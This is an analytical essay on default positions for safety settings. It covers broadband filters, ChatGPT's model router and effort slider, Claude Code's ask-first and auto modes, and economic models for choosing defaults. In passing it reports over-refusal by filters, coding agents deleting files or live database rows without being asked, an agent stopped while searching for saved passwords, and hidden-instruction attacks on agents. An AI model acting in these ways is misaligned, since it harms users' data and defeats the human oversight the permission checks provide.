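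The share of customers who wanted the filter is probably somewhere between the 8% who accepted it when Sky asked them directly and the 62% who had it after Sky switched it on. The two groups differed, since one was made up of new customers and the other of existing ones. An active choice might settle the matter for a product with a single user, but the person choosing a home filter is often not the child it is meant to protect, so a parent's indifference is a weaker argument for leaving it off.

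The filter also did harm that take-up figures don't measure. Sky received an average of 110 reports a month about sites in the wrong category and agreed with about 27 of them. Providers' filters blocked some sites that help victims of sexual abuse and people who self-harm. This is the equivalent of over-refusal in an AI system, and it is hardest on a teenager who needs such a site and would have to ask a parent to unblock it.

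None of Willis's conditions about a hostile company applied to Sky, which supported the default. Sky extended it to new customers in July 2016, as Engadget's *Sky's adult broadband filters now on by default for new customers* (2016) reported. That autumn, an Ofcom witness told a Lords committee that default-on filters had the most success, "if success is measured by take-up". The other providers hadn't followed Sky. Virgin, for instance, preferred that customers actively choose their settings.

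Sky asked whether to keep the filter on its page for blocked sites, when the filter had just blocked someone, so the account holder could see at least one thing it blocked before deciding. The overdraft rule, by contrast, let banks collect a single agreement in advance, when most customers didn't expect to need it. A bank could have asked its customers at the cash machine, with the fee on the screen, each time a withdrawal was about to overdraw the account.

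## How users of AI products respond to defaults

AI companies can see which settings their customers change, but they have released only scattered figures. The most detailed cover how long a model reasons before answering and how often a coding agent stops to ask permission. Of these two settings, only the permission setting is a safety setting. However, ChatGPT's model menu also had a default, and OpenAI released usage figures from before and after it changed.

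### ChatGPT's model menu

Until August 2025, the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-4o, which answered straight away. Users had to pick from a menu if they wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. GPT-5 came with a router that made this choice for each question. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

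Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, took this as a sign of how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. That seems right, and it is most striking for Plus subscribers, because before the launch about 93% of them used no reasoning model on a given day even though they were paying for ChatGPT.

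The change of default probably doesn't explain the whole increase. GPT-5 was a new model, open to free users from the start, and many people must have tried it out of curiosity. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI was also raising its limits on reasoning. The percentages also don't separate people whose questions the router sent to the reasoning model from people who asked for it themselves.

Within days, OpenAI gave users some of the choice back. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) describes a new menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", a limit of 3,000 Thinking messages a week, and the return of several older models for Plus subscribers. Altman endorsed the default when he announced the menu, saying that "most users will want Auto".

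Some users had wanted GPT-4o back because they liked its warmth and conversational style. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among the subscribers who could select it. Still, very few people used the model once they had to look for it, although it had been most people's default a few months earlier. Improvements in the newer models may also explain some of the decline.

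In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. If daily use of reasoning among free users then fell back to about 1%, the router had caused most of the earlier rise. If it stayed near 7%, people had learned to ask for reasoning themselves. The August 2025 figures predate the change, so they can't show which happened.

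### The effort slider

ChatGPT has since moved further from automatic choice. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much thought goes into each answer (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users got a "Think" button for harder questions.

By October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the slider ran from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, but the Plus plan didn't include the top two levels. On the Plus and Pro plans, ChatGPT no longer moves from Instant to a higher level when a question is difficult, and typing "think harder" doesn't change the level. It can still switch automatically for safety reasons. A subscriber who leaves the slider on Instant therefore gets an instant answer even to a tax question, so the starting position matters more than it did with the router.

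The Decoder doubted that the slider would help, because users had largely ignored the model switcher. Experience with Claude Code, which has a similar control, provides some support for this. In February 2026 its default effort level was high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the product.

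Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then tried to make the effort setting more visible with notices at startup and a selector next to the text box, but its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that "most users retained the medium effort default". On 7 April the company raised the default again.

Here many people had a reason to switch, the control was easy to reach, and the product kept reminding them of it. Anthropic doesn't give a percentage, and some of those who stayed at medium may have liked the faster answers. The complaints are also an unreliable guide to how many people wanted high effort, because a bug introduced on 26 March was making the model forgetful at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported in April that paying users of another Anthropic product, Claude's desktop version, couldn't change the effort level.

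### Leaving the ask-first default

By contrast, many Claude Code users switched away from its original permission setting, which was to ask before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative".

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic described this as trust building gradually, but added that some of the rise may come from users changing the default, under which Claude Code asks for approval, to suit their preferences (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

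New and experienced users may also have differed from the start. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Heavy users see far more approval prompts than most people and have more to gain from turning them off. The experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that some had switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

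By June 2026 many users had loosened the default in ways that were hard to see from their chosen mode alone. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. A rule that approves anything run by the Python programming language, for example, in effect approves almost any command. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

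The ask-first default was slippery and the medium effort default was sticky, in the terms used for overdrafts and filters. The users were much the same people, so the difference probably lies in the settings. Medium effort gives a slightly worse answer, and the user has to guess whether high effort would have given a better one. A permission prompt interrupts the work, sometimes hundreds of times, and often includes a button that prevents the next one. The prompts therefore reminded users to change the setting when they were most tempted to do so.

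People who leave a cautious default may skip the moderate settings and turn the protection off entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned approval off, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often turning approval off leads to harm. In 31 reports, the problem was an uninformative prompt. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

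### The switch to auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode as an option for Team customers. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Anthropic argued that the old default had stopped protecting people because users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber reports a figure of 93% from the company's earlier research.

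A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users approve requests carelessly. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. This shows that users can be critical when a question interests them, but they usually reject a plan because they want something built differently, not because they have spotted a danger.

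Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts give the full breakdown:

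| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught only six. Running auto mode and also asking these testers to approve every command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have brought back every interruption that auto mode removes.

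The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being assessed, which tends to make people more careful. The experiment is convincing evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how often Claude Code's actual users do so.

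Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

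This comparison measures real consequences, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Auto mode was still optional, so the people using it had chosen it, perhaps for different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. These flagging rates are hypothetical, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the real ones.

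### Fatigue and preference

Approval fatigue means people stop examining requests because they get too many. Anthropic's testers showed this pattern, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But 17% is already very low, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the failures. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands.

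People did much better in an experiment with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, spending and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants either approved each action, left the checking to a model, or set their own rules in advance.

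Participants in Yan's study who had to approve each action let through about 40% of the unrequested ones, a much lower share than the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. The automated reviewer let through about 46%, so it had no clear advantage over people. Yan's participants had practised on examples and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for actions they should have stopped. The difference suggests that Anthropic's result depends on what Claude Code's prompts look like and how often they appear. Yan's study also used a different automated reviewer, so its result doesn't contradict the 89% for auto mode.

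The participants who set their own rules did worst, letting through about 60% of unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval.

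An active choice may be an unreliable way to find out what people want. When asked in advance, Yan's participants overwhelmingly wanted the agent to check with them. Claude Code's agent checked with users from the start, and many of them stopped it from asking. These were different people doing different work, but a company that made everyone pick a permission setting at sign-up might well record a strong preference for prompts that users would abandon within a month.

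*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their decisions about an agent's actions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure affected how closely they looked. On this view, someone who has approved 200 harmless commands hasn't consented to the next one, and a high approval rate is a reason to redesign the prompts but doesn't show what should replace them.

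### Who was moved to auto mode

When Anthropic changed the default, it treated people differently according to their plan and whether they had saved a setting:

| User | From 14 August 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or Team plan, no saved setting | Auto mode, with a notice | Auto mode, with a notice |
| Individual or Team plan, another mode saved | Keeps that mode, but may get a one-time question about switching | Keeps that mode, after a one-time question |
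| Enterprise plan, direct model access or a cloud provider, no saved setting | Asks first unless someone opts in to auto mode | Auto mode |

Anthropic at first kept auto mode opt-in for business customers so that their administrators had time to review the change. According to a user writing as timwei (2026) in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, an update on 25 September extended the auto mode default to every plan. Administrators can still set a different default for their whole organisation or disable auto mode. Anthropic says that organisations using its configuration for American health-privacy law still start in the ask-first mode. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and Team plans.

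A rule that respects saved settings favors users whose choices leave a record. Users who had considered the options and decided to keep the ask-first default had no reason to save anything. Anthropic's software could not distinguish them from users who had never opened the settings, so it moved both groups to auto mode. Users who had saved a setting that bypasses the checks could keep it by answering no to one question. The change therefore loosened the setting automatically for some of the most cautious users, but tightened it for some of the least cautious only if they agreed.

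Broad personal rules were an exception, because auto mode suspends any rule that would allow almost any command, such as the one for Python, until the user leaves that mode. For someone with such a rule and no saved mode, the new default could be stricter than what they had before.

Users can leave auto mode with one keyboard shortcut, so switching takes little effort in either direction. The reminders to switch are less balanced, because command prompts in the ask-first mode can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. This resembles the "Get fuller answers" button that a developer could put under every refusal. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers can give its agents longer tasks, though the users who had been bypassing the checks had made it clear that they wanted fewer interruptions too.

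### Evidence and objections since the switch

Most of the published evidence about auto mode comes from before it became the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Both figures appeared a week before the switch, when people using auto mode had opted in, so they may not apply to people who have since been moved to it by default.

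Vorwerck's interviews suggest that informed users adjust permissions to suit the task. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent has access to live infrastructure. Another at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches out of auto mode when the agent is reviewing colleagues' code. Anthropic chose satisfied customers for these interviews, but even they leave the default when a mistake would be serious, which users who have never noticed the setting can't do.

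Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, raises the concern that a default also covers everyone who never thought about it. Vonk had already chosen auto mode in June and knew what it did. In September, timwei admitted to using auto mode every day without being able to explain what it blocked, until one night it stopped the agent from searching the computer for saved passwords. One person's experience proves little, but it shows how a default can stay in place without the user really deciding to keep it.

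Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval and objects mainly to the confidence placed in it. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads. He would prefer to limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

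The most useful missing figure is the share of people who have gone back to ask-first mode since August. Anthropic's announcement, last updated in October, doesn't include it. A low share could mean that people are satisfied with auto mode or that they haven't paid attention to the setting, so it would help to know how many went back after auto mode blocked something or let through something they didn't want. Anthropic could also compare users who started in August with those who had saved a setting earlier, though the two groups would differ in experience.

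### Content filters

In their main guides, Google, Microsoft and Cohere explain which content filter setting applies by default, but not what share of developers or users change it. The ChatGPT and Claude Code figures can't be used to estimate that share, because they come from people who set their own controls and experience the results. A developer, by contrast, chooses a filter for other people and may never read the blocked messages.

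Complaints about refusals may push developers to loosen a strict filter, much as permission prompts pushed Claude Code's users towards automatic approval. A filter that is off, as Gemini's adjustable filters are by default, gives developers no similar reminder of the setting. If so, developers should change strict defaults more often than loose ones, even when both suit their products equally well. Google could check this by comparing how many developers changed the filters on models that started at "block some" with how many have changed them on models that start at "off".

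## Calculating the best default position

Even if a laboratory knew exactly how many customers would keep each default, it would still have to decide which one to set. Economists and lawyers have proposed several rules for choosing a default, mostly for pensions and contracts, and these rules can give opposite answers. A simple model helps show why.

### A model with three positions

Each user prefers one position of a safety setting and suffers a misfit loss in any other. Someone who leaves the default avoids that loss but pays the switching cost. A user who compares the two correctly bears whichever is smaller, and the position they end up in also causes some external harm. The cost of a default, for each user, is therefore:

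the smaller of (misfit loss at the default, switching cost) + external harm at the user's final position

The best default is the one with the lowest total across all users.

Suppose 100 users have a setting with three positions. Twenty prefer cautious, 50 prefer standard and 30 prefer permissive. The misfit loss is 1 for a position one step from the user's preference and 4 for a position two steps from it. Each user causes external harm of 0.1 at cautious, 0.4 at standard and 1 at permissive. These numbers are invented, but you can think of the losses and harms as dollars a month.

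If the default is cautious and switching costs 2, the 50 users who prefer standard stay and lose 1 each. The 30 who prefer permissive would lose 4 each by staying, so they switch at a cost of 2 each. Users' own costs are 50 + 60 = 110. The 70 users at cautious cause a combined harm of 7 and the 30 at permissive cause 30, so the total is 147. The table shows the same calculation for every default, and for a lower switching cost of 0.5.

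| Switching cost | Default | Users who switch | Users' own costs | External harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cautious | 30 | 110 | 37 | 147 |
| 2 | Standard | 0 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | Permissive | 20 | 90 | 82 | 172 |
| 0.5 | Cautious | 80 | 40 | 52 | 92 |
| 0.5 | Standard | 50 | 25 | 52 | 77 |
| 0.5 | Permissive | 70 | 35 | 52 | 87 |

Standard is the best default in both cases. When the switching cost is 2, the cautious default prevents only 3 more units of harm than the standard one and raises users' total costs by 60. The 30 users who prefer permissive would keep a standard default, but they switch away from a cautious one. Users who switch choose the position they like best, so these 30 move to permissive, where they cause 30 units of harm instead of 12. If the harm at permissive were above 1.1 per user, the cautious default would cause more harm than the standard one.

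When the effort of switching is set at 0.5, users switch even if the default is only one step from the position they prefer, so everyone ends up in their preferred position and external harm is 52 whatever the default. The default still affects how many users have to switch, but it no longer reduces harm to others. Easier switching benefits users and lowers the total from 90 to 77, although external harm rises from 40 to 52. A laboratory that makes a safety setting very easy to change therefore can't also rely on the default to limit harm.

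### What most users want, and fewest opt-outs

The simplest rule is to pick the position that most users want, which in the example is the standard position. In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested instead picking the default that the fewest people opt out of. This rule also gives the standard position here, and a laboratory can apply it by counting opt-outs, without asking users what they prefer.

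Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, explain why the rule of fewest opt-outs often works. Suppose that switching costs *c*, that the misfit loss rises with the square of the distance from the default, and that people's preferences are spread evenly around it. People keep the default if their loss is at most *c*. The average of a squared distance over that range is a third of its maximum, so people who keep the default lose *c*/3 on average and save *c*. If they give future benefits a weight β below 1, as in the model of postponement used for the Afghan experiment, they put up with losses of up to *c*/β. The average net gain from keeping the default is then:

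*c* × (1 − 1/(3β))

The gain is two-thirds of the switching cost when β is 1, 44% when β is 0.6, and zero when β is one-third. Below one-third, people who keep the default lose more than they save, so the best default is the one that most people switch away from.

A safety setting usually has only a few positions, which strengthens the case for choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. If most people who keep a default prefer that position, their average loss from a poorly matched setting is close to zero, however much they procrastinate. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that when there are few positions and switching is easy enough, this rule holds even for strong procrastinators, provided the choice doesn't harm others and switching is equally easy for people with different preferences.

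That last condition could easily fail for safety settings. If the developers who want more caution are mostly hobbyists who find the documentation hard to follow, each of them benefits more from not having to switch than an experienced developer does. The laboratory should then give their opt-outs more weight. In one of Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's simulations, where the burden of switching was strongly correlated with preferences, defaults chosen by a simple count of opt-outs never achieved 95% of the possible benefit. Defaults chosen by the weighted count achieved over 99% as long as at least about half of people opted out.

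Minimising opt-outs also works poorly when users form two camps. In simulations with two popular positions and 60% of people keeping the default, it sometimes achieved only 75% to 80% of the possible benefit. The default that the fewest people left fell between the two camps, close enough for both to tolerate but not what either wanted. A laboratory that serves both children's apps and crime writers might therefore get very few complaints about a middling filter.

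The rule also gives no weight to anyone who would keep whichever of the two defaults they were given. Many developers may never open the settings. If those who open them always choose for themselves, the laboratory should choose the default that best suits those who never do, even if more developers then opt out.

### Requiring a choice

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a third rule, requiring an active choice. A large American financial company had done this by accident. Until November 1997, it required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. Only 5% failed to return it, although there was no penalty. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, and employees who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

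Three months after employees joined the company, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among those who had received the form than among those hired under the telephone system. The telephone group took about 30 months to reach similar savings rates. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but most of these changes made joining more attractive, so they probably don't explain why enrolment fell. Carroll and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of requiring a choice from the effect of using a paper form.

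Their model of procrastination favours a different policy depending on the people involved:

- If people want similar things and procrastinate little, the best default is in the middle of their preferences.
- If they want very different things and procrastinate only a little, the best default is towards one end.
- If they procrastinate a lot, an active choice is best, even if their preferences differ only slightly.

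A default at one end of the range can help because people whose preferred position is moderately far from the default are often the worst off. They lose out by delaying, but the mismatch is too small to make them act. Moving the default further away gets some of them to switch at once. With a safety setting, however, a cautious default at one end would send those same people towards looser positions, and the pension model doesn't account for any harm this causes to others.

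In the three-position example, requiring an active choice is the worst policy if switching is a real loss of 2 per user. All 100 users bear that loss, so their own losses come to 200, and harm of 52 brings the total to 252. Under the standard default, nobody bears the switching loss.

### What the switching cost really is

The example assumes that the switching cost is a real loss to the user. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, argue that we can't determine from people's choices whether it is. If someone stays in a default that leaves them worse off by 1 a month, they behave as if the switching cost were at least that large. They may be avoiding real mental work. They may also have overestimated the work or never noticed the setting, and in either case switching would have been little or no loss to them.

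This is a problem for any rule based on what users choose, because their choices depend on the default. In the example, fifty users prefer the standard position, but none of them ends up with it under a cautious default. A laboratory can estimate users' preferences and apparent switching costs by comparing their choices under different defaults, but it still has to judge how much of the apparent cost is real. The table shows how much this judgement matters in the example when users behave as if switching costs 2.

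| Policy | Total if the whole cost is real | Total if none of it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious default | 147 | 87 |
| Standard default | 90 | 90 |
| Permissive default | 172 | 132 |
| Active choice | 252 | 52 |

Active choice can be the worst or the best of the three defaults depending on how much of the apparent cost is real, even if users behave the same way. It beats the standard default if less than 19% of that cost is real. In Goldin and Reck's pension data, the threshold was 8%, or about $160 for the median employee. Above that threshold, the best policy was the default that the fewest employees opted out of, which at that company was the contribution rate that earned the employer's maximum contribution.

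Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that almost any contribution rate could be the best default under some theory of why people keep the default. They still thought the case was fairly robust for two rates, zero and the highest rate that the employer matched.

For safety settings, the answer probably differs between users. A developer who has never heard of the filter would lose little from a question at sign-up. One who has to work out which position is better would need to put in more effort, as Roshan's employees did. This also limits how far the theory applies, because Bernheim and Mueller Gastell assume that people know what they want and only have to carry out the change. Someone who still has to decide can choose badly, which weakens the case for active choice. People who opt out without learning what the setting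 does make the same kind of mistake.

Defaults can also change what people want. In laboratory experiments by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022), people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. If some of the 50 users who prefer standard do so only because the AI laboratory made it the default, then the 20/50/30 split depends partly on the laboratory's own choice. The laboratory could make almost any default look popular by choosing it. An active choice avoids this problem, provided the sign-up page doesn't recommend an answer.

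### Defaults that nobody wants

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts and lawmakers should sometimes choose a default because people dislike it. They called this a penalty default. One of their examples was an English case from 1854, in which a carrier was slow to deliver a broken mill shaft for repair. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier couldn't have foreseen them. This rule is bad for customers who would lose a lot from a delay, but they can avoid it by telling the carrier about the potential loss in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

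An active choice makes people decide, whereas a penalty default also makes them reveal information to the other party. A laboratory could block most sensitive topics until a developer says who the product is for. It would then learn which customers serve children and which serve hospitals, and could check the claims that matter most.

A penalty default has to be bad enough to make people act. When the burden of switching is 2 in the example, the 50 users who prefer standard would rather put up with the cautious default than switch, so it isn't a penalty for them. People also have to notice the penalty. Refusals are easier to notice than harmful answers that the system fails to block, so a strict default can force disclosure in a way that a loose one can't.

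Goldin and Reck treat penalty defaults and active choice as equivalent in their model, but they note the objection that some people stay passive however much it harms them. Their example of a penalty default is a law that takes the entire estate of anyone who dies without a will. Most people would write a will, but the families of those who didn't would inherit nothing. In a later reply to a critic, Ayres accepted that the best rule in his model with Gertner could depend on subtle differences in the parties' costs of writing their own terms.

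### Personalised defaults

A laboratory that knew which setting each user wanted could start them on it. In the example, nobody would have to switch or put up with a setting that didn't suit them, so the only remaining loss would be external harm of 52. That is far better than the total loss of 90 under the standard default, even though external harm is higher.

A laboratory that can recognise only one group gains more from some groups than from others. These figures again use a switching cost of 2, with standard as the default for everyone else:

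- If it recognises the 30 users who prefer permissive and starts them there, the total is 78.
- If it recognises the 20 who prefer cautious and starts them there, the total is 64.

The cautious group is smaller, but giving its members the stricter settings they want also reduces harm to other people, while giving the permissive group looser settings increases it. This supports focusing on identifying users who need more protection, as OpenAI does when it estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18.

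Carroll and colleagues doubted that employers could personalise defaults much, because employee records don't show many of the differences between employees. Employers also worried about the legal risk of treating staff unequally. The main exception was pension investments, where many plans used target retirement funds as the default.

The laboratory can still use imperfect information to sort users into groups and look for the best default for each group, but it has to allow for the differences that remain within them. A group labelled "education" might include both a primary school app and a university course on genocide. A developer who learns that medical products get a looser default may also falsely describe a product as medical.

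### External harm and fixed limits

External harm is a reason to make the default more cautious than users would choose for themselves, but only within limits. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell consider a case with a continuous range of positions, where users' preferences follow a bell curve and switching costs are low. If the setter cares only about users, the best default is the most common preference. As external harm becomes more important, the default should become more cautious, but by no more than one standard deviation. On a scale from permissive to cautious, this puts the best default between the 50th and 84th percentiles of what users want.

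The limit exists because people keep the default only when it is close to the setting they wanted. It gives those who wanted a slightly looser setting more caution than they would have chosen, and those who wanted a slightly stricter one less. The net benefit depends on how far the first group outnumbers the second, and is largest where the bell curve falls most steeply. A default set beyond that point influences fewer people.

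The result can change if enough users want the most cautious position available, or something close to it. The strictest default can then be the best one, because it is not too loose for any user.

When harm is severe, a fixed limit may do better than any default. The next table uses the earlier example with a switching cost of 2, but multiplies external harm at every position by the same factor. The last column shows the result if the laboratory removes the other two positions and keeps everyone at cautious.

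| External harm | Standard default | Cautious default | Everyone fixed at cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 90 | 147 | 180 |
| 4 times | 210 | 258 | 210 |
| 10 times | 450 | 480 | 270 |
| 20 times | 850 | 850 | 370 |

Once harm is more than four times as high, the fixed limit is the best policy. The cautious default does as well as the standard one only when harm is 20 times as high, and at that point the fixed limit produces less than half the loss of either. In this example, a strict default with an easy exit to the loosest position is never the best policy, because it inconveniences the users who cause little harm without stopping those who cause the most.

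A fixed limit can be worthwhile at lower levels of harm if it removes only the loosest position. Suppose users lose 0.5 each by switching, harm is at its original level, and standard is the default. If the laboratory removes permissive, the 30 users who wanted it lose 1 each by staying at standard instead of 0.5 each by switching. Their combined loss rises by 15, but external harm falls by 18, so the total falls from 77 to 74. In general, removing a position is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the extra loss to the people who would have switched to it.

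The calculation becomes more one-sided if a few people cause most of the harm. Suppose that one of the 30 permissive users is planning a crime and accounts for all 30 units of harm at that position. This person will take the trouble to switch under any default. If the position is removed, the other 29 users lose a total of 14.5 units, but most of the 30 units of harm could be prevented. Anthropic's block on biology requests in Fable 5 is based on the same reasoning. Both policies prevent less harm if the person can get the same help from another company's model.

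The laboratory could also charge for the loosest position, an option between a default and a fixed limit. If it charged 0.6 for permissive, equal to the extra harm it causes compared with standard, the 30 users would face a cost of 1.1 to avoid a loss of 1, so they would stay at standard. The total would be 74, the same as with the fixed limit, but a user with a stronger need could still pay for permissive. For this reason, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell consider using defaults to control external harm only where the setter can't charge for it. A price would not stop a well-funded criminal, so a check on who is asking may work better for the most dangerous uses.

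### What a laboratory would have to measure

AI laboratories publish refusal rates and harmful compliance rates for some of their models, but they don't appear to have published the inputs that this model needs:

- **The positions users prefer.** Bernheim and Mueller Gastell recommend a trial in which people have to choose. For permission settings, a laboratory should ask again after a month, since the people in Yan's study who asked an agent to check with them then approved most of what it shouldn't have done.
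- **The misfit loss.** A count of wrongly blocked requests isn't enough, because a blocked joke and a blocked question about an overdose cost the user very different amounts.
- **The switching cost, and how much of it is real.** Researchers could ask what people would pay to avoid a similar task, and test how many developers know that the setting exists.
- **External harm at each position.** This is probably the hardest to estimate. Harmful compliance rates don't capture what anyone does with the answers.

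In the example, the cautious default performs badly because a two-step misfit counts as a loss of 4, which is enough to make the permissive users leave. If the loss were 1.9, they would stay. The cautious default would then total 117 and would beat the standard default once harm was about twice as high, instead of 20 times. A laboratory could find out which case it is in without measuring everything, by running a randomised trial of a stricter default and recording which position people switched to.

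## Who should set the default

A laboratory can run a trial to measure how many harmless questions a stricter default would block, but the trial can't determine how many blocked questions are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, or how much a stranger's safety should count against a customer's convenience. Whoever sets the default decides both for everyone who keeps it, so it matters what the setter knows and what they gain from getting it wrong.

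### The laboratory

The laboratory has tested the model, sees problems across all its customers, and can correct a bad default for everyone at once. It also decides how much anyone else may change. OpenAI sets out these limits in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Most defaults in the Spec are behaviours rather than menu settings, and a developer or user changes one by telling the model to act differently.

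Every rule in the Spec and every instruction a model receives has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI announced the newest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the ranking of levels fundamentally unchanged. The table therefore uses the definitions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

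| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody outside OpenAI | Refusing to help someone make a bomb |
| System | Nobody outside OpenAI, which can vary it by product or by the user's age | Extra safeguards for under-18s |
| Developer | The developer or OpenAI | Discussing only the products a shop sells |
| User | A user or developer who asks explicitly | Approaching questions objectively |
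| Guideline | A user or developer, even by implication | Not swearing, unless someone asks for a realistic pirate |

Root and system rules are fixed limits. User-level rules and guidelines are both defaults, but a hint is enough to override a guideline, while a user-level rule holds until someone explicitly asks for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this difference by saying that defaults such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

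A pension plan's default contribution rate stays at 3% until somebody changes it, but a chatbot can move a user off the default by guessing what they want. The new Spec leaves more room for guessing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand people's preferences, and it drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can adapt to each person. However, a passage quoted by Mowshowitz limits this. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

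The October version also changed the rule on controlling side effects, such as the files an agent might delete while tidying a desktop, from a fixed root rule to a user-level default. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice, because users could already authorise such effects, but regrets the change anyway. The regret seems reasonable because side effects can affect people other than the user, which is the usual argument for a fixed limit.

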